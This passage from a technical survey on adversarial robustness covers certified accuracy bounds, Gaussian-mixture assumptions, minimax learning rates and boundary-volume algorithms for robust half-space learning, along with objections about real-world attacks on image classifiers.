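On ImageNet, the method reached 45.7% at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. DensePure, the best method in that comparison, reached 67.0% and 42.2% but took about 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 minutes for the first method.

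These figures are not strict guarantees, because the method only estimates the Lipschitz constant.

The guarantee also depends on how close the features are to a Gaussian mixture. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true feature distribution and the fitted mixture is at most κ, the certified accuracy under the true distribution is at most √(κ/2) lower than under the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 could therefore lower it by up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 by up to 100, which leaves no guarantee. Small mismatches in individual features add up. If the 128 features were independent and each had a divergence of only 0.01, the certified accuracy could drop by up to 80 points. The features of every class passed a standard normality test, but that test checks only their asymmetry and the weight of their tails, and does not limit the divergence.

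Even if the features were exactly Gaussian, the dominance result would not carry over to images. The Lipschitz constant gives a ball that contains every feature change the adversary can cause, which is enough for a certificate. But the adversary may be unable to reach most of that ball, so a classifier optimal against the whole ball need not be optimal against the real attack. Another classifier could also do better by using information in the image that the encoder discards.

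### How fast can a classifier learn without a Gaussian model?

Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with two weaker ones. The probability of each class varies smoothly with the input, to a degree s, and the probability that an input has class probabilities within t of one half is at most of order t^k. Inputs fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly. For the hardest distribution of this kind, when sk < 1, the best learning method has a robust risk above the ordinary Bayes risk by about

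n^(−s(1+k)/(2s+d)) + ε^(s(1+k)/(s+1)).

When sk is above 1, the second term is simply of order ε. (At sk = 1, it can have an additional logarithmic factor.)

The first term is the excess from having only n examples, and the second remains even if the distribution is known. With s = 1, k = ½, d = 2 and ε = 0.01, both terms are about 0.03 at n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, so more examples can no longer remove most of the excess. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing n from 1 to 50,000 reduces the first term by only half a percent. Learning from images at a reasonable rate must therefore depend on more structure than smoothness.

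If the class probabilities vary more smoothly in some directions than in others, the first term depends on an average smoothness across directions, while the second depends on the least smooth direction, because the adversary can perturb the input in that direction.

### Algorithms that keep the boundary small

Two recent papers study whether a computer can efficiently find an accurate and robust classifier. They measure robustness by boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. A classifier's robust risk is at most its standard risk plus its boundary volume.

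The usual efficient algorithm for learning a half-space from noisy labels fits a polynomial and predicts its sign. The resulting classifier can be nearly as accurate as the best half-space but much less robust. For example, the sign of the product x₁x₂…x₁₀₀ changes whenever one coordinate crosses zero. For standard Gaussian inputs and ε = 0.01, this rule has a boundary volume of about 55%, compared with 0.8% for a half-space through the origin.

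In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) limit how often random noise may change the polynomial's output. Finally, they relabel points whose label differs from that of most nearby points. For a chosen accuracy τ, the classifier's error is within order τ of the best half-space's, and its boundary volume is of order ε + τ.

Their theorem covers inputs with a log-concave distribution whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The mixture of the two Gaussian classes has such a distribution exactly when ‖μ‖ is at most 1. In that case, once the inputs are centred and rescaled, the algorithm finds a classifier with nearly the smallest standard risk and a small boundary volume. The theorem does not guarantee that the classifier's robust risk is near the optimum, because the bound on boundary volume contains an unspecified constant.

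Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) go beyond half-spaces in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. For standard Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, they learn a classifier whose error is within τ of the best among all classifiers with boundary volume at most K·r at every radius r. The learned classifier's boundary volume is of order Kε. For balls, K is a constant that does not depend on the dimension d, but for general convex sets it can grow like d^(1/4).

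Checking how much a polynomial can change within a ball is computationally hard in general. Lange and colleagues therefore add a variable a for the distance the adversary may move, and look for a polynomial Q(x, a) that increases with a at least as fast as it changes in any direction of x. If this holds everywhere, Q(x, a) is at least as large as Q(x + z, 0) for every perturbation z of length at most a, which gives an upper limit on the perturbed values without a search over perturbations. The algorithm enforces the condition approximately and then smooths the polynomial.

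Neither algorithm is practical for images. The first takes about d^(1/τ²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With only 100 dimensions and τ = 0.1, that is 100^100 steps. Known lower bounds for a broad class of learning methods suggest that no method can be much faster at this level of generality.

### Are Gaussian classes too simple?

The main objection to applying the dominance result to real classifiers is that photographs are not Gaussian. An image drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as photographs of cats would look like a coloured blur. Dobriban and colleagues reply that Gaussians approximate many datasets well, including images produced by some generative networks.

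The result survives small departures from the model. Suppose we could turn each class into its Gaussian by moving every input by at most η. Applying the dominance lemma at radius ε + η shows that, for any network, some threshold rule does at least as well on the real data at radius ε as the network does at radius ε + 2η. This covers rounding and other small distortions, but we have no reason to expect η to be small for the raw pixels of photographs.

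A second objection is that real attacks often do not fit inside a small ball. Kim and Kwon mention stickers that fool stop-sign recognition systems, eyeglasses designed to defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear. A sticker may change a few pixels completely, and the adversary can choose where to put it. The set of all such changes is not convex, so the shifted-pair proof doesn't cover it. If the adversary can use stickers as well as small perturbations, the lower limit on robust risk still holds, but a threshold rule may no longer be the best defence.

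Dobriban and colleagues' stronger reply is that, in the model, no training method can remove the conflict between standard and robust risk when the Gaussian classes are unequally common. This refutes the idea that better training can always eliminate the conflict, but it doesn't show that photographs have the same conflict, or how large it would be. There would be none if photographs of different classes were always more than 2ε apart. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Javanmard and Mehrabi showing that, when data have a low-dimensional structure, a classifier can be nearly optimal for both risks.
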